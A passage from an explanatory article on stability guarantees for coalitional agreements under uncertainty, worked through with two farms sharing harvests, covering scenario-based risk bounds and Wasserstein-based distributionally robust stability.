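The guarantee can be tightened once the farms see which records affected their choice. Suppose the farms have 232 records each and choose the division closest to an even split that passes the test. With the best years above, farm 1 gets 4.6 and farm 2 gets 3.4. Only farm 1's best year affected the choice, so the bound falls from 10% to 7.7%. If farm 1's best year had been 3.8, the farms would have chosen the even split, no record would have affected the choice, and the bound would have been 5.4%.

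Keeping samples private also weakens the guarantee. If the farms pooled their 464 records and could work out both farms' harvests from each one, the same formula, applied to the records as a single sample, would guarantee a risk of at most 3.7%.

Pantazis and colleagues also give a guarantee that covers every division in the scenario core at once. It requires many more samples, because the number of samples that can affect the result grows with the number of coalitions instead of the number of players. For ten players, their worst-case bound is about 80,000 samples per player.

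Each of these guarantees covers only one future state. If the agreement has a 10% chance of breaking each year and the years are independent, the chance that it breaks at least once in ten years is about 65%.

Sometimes no division passes the test. This happens with the original farms as soon as farm 1 has recorded a wet year and farm 2 a dry one, because both then demand 6 out of 8. In such cases, Pantazis and colleagues choose the division with the smallest total shortfall over all samples, and bound its risk by counting the samples in which some coalition would have earned more by leaving. This division gives 6 to whichever farm has recorded more of its own good years and 2 to the other. The farm that gets 2 would still leave about half the time. The bound requires harvests that vary continuously, so it would apply to the farms only if their harvests varied a little around 6 and 0. Tying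 pay to the weather would solve the farms' problem, but the method allows only fixed payments.

### Guarding against nearby distributions

Past samples are a poor guide if the probabilities change. Distributionally robust stability therefore requires an agreement to remain stable under every distribution close to the observed one. In a related 2023 paper, Pantazis, Franci, Grammatico and Margellos measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

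Applied to the original farms, the idea could require that each farm receive at least the average harvest it would get alone under every distribution within a distance ρ of the observed one. Suppose that half the recorded years were wet. Changing a dry year into a wet one raises farm 1's harvest by 6, so setting ρ = 1 allows the probability of a wet year to rise by 1/6, to 2/3. Farm 1's average then rises from 3 to 4. Farm 2's average rises in the same way if dry years become more likely.

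| Distance allowed | Highest probability of a farm's good year | Each farm must receive | Possible payments to farm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 3 | 3 to 5 |
| 0.5 | 7/12 | 3.5 | 3.5 to 4.5 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | None |

At distance 0, nature follows the observed odds and the game reduces to the expected game. At distance 3, nature can make either farm's good year certain, and no fixed payments are stable. Each farm's demand is based on odds that favour that farm, although wet and dry years cannot both become more likely.

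With worst-case worths, a hostile nature made leaving unattractive, but here it chooses the odds that make leaving most attractive, because it works against the agreement. If the odds stay the same, the farms can allow a smaller distance as their records grow, but long records do not protect them against a change in the climate.
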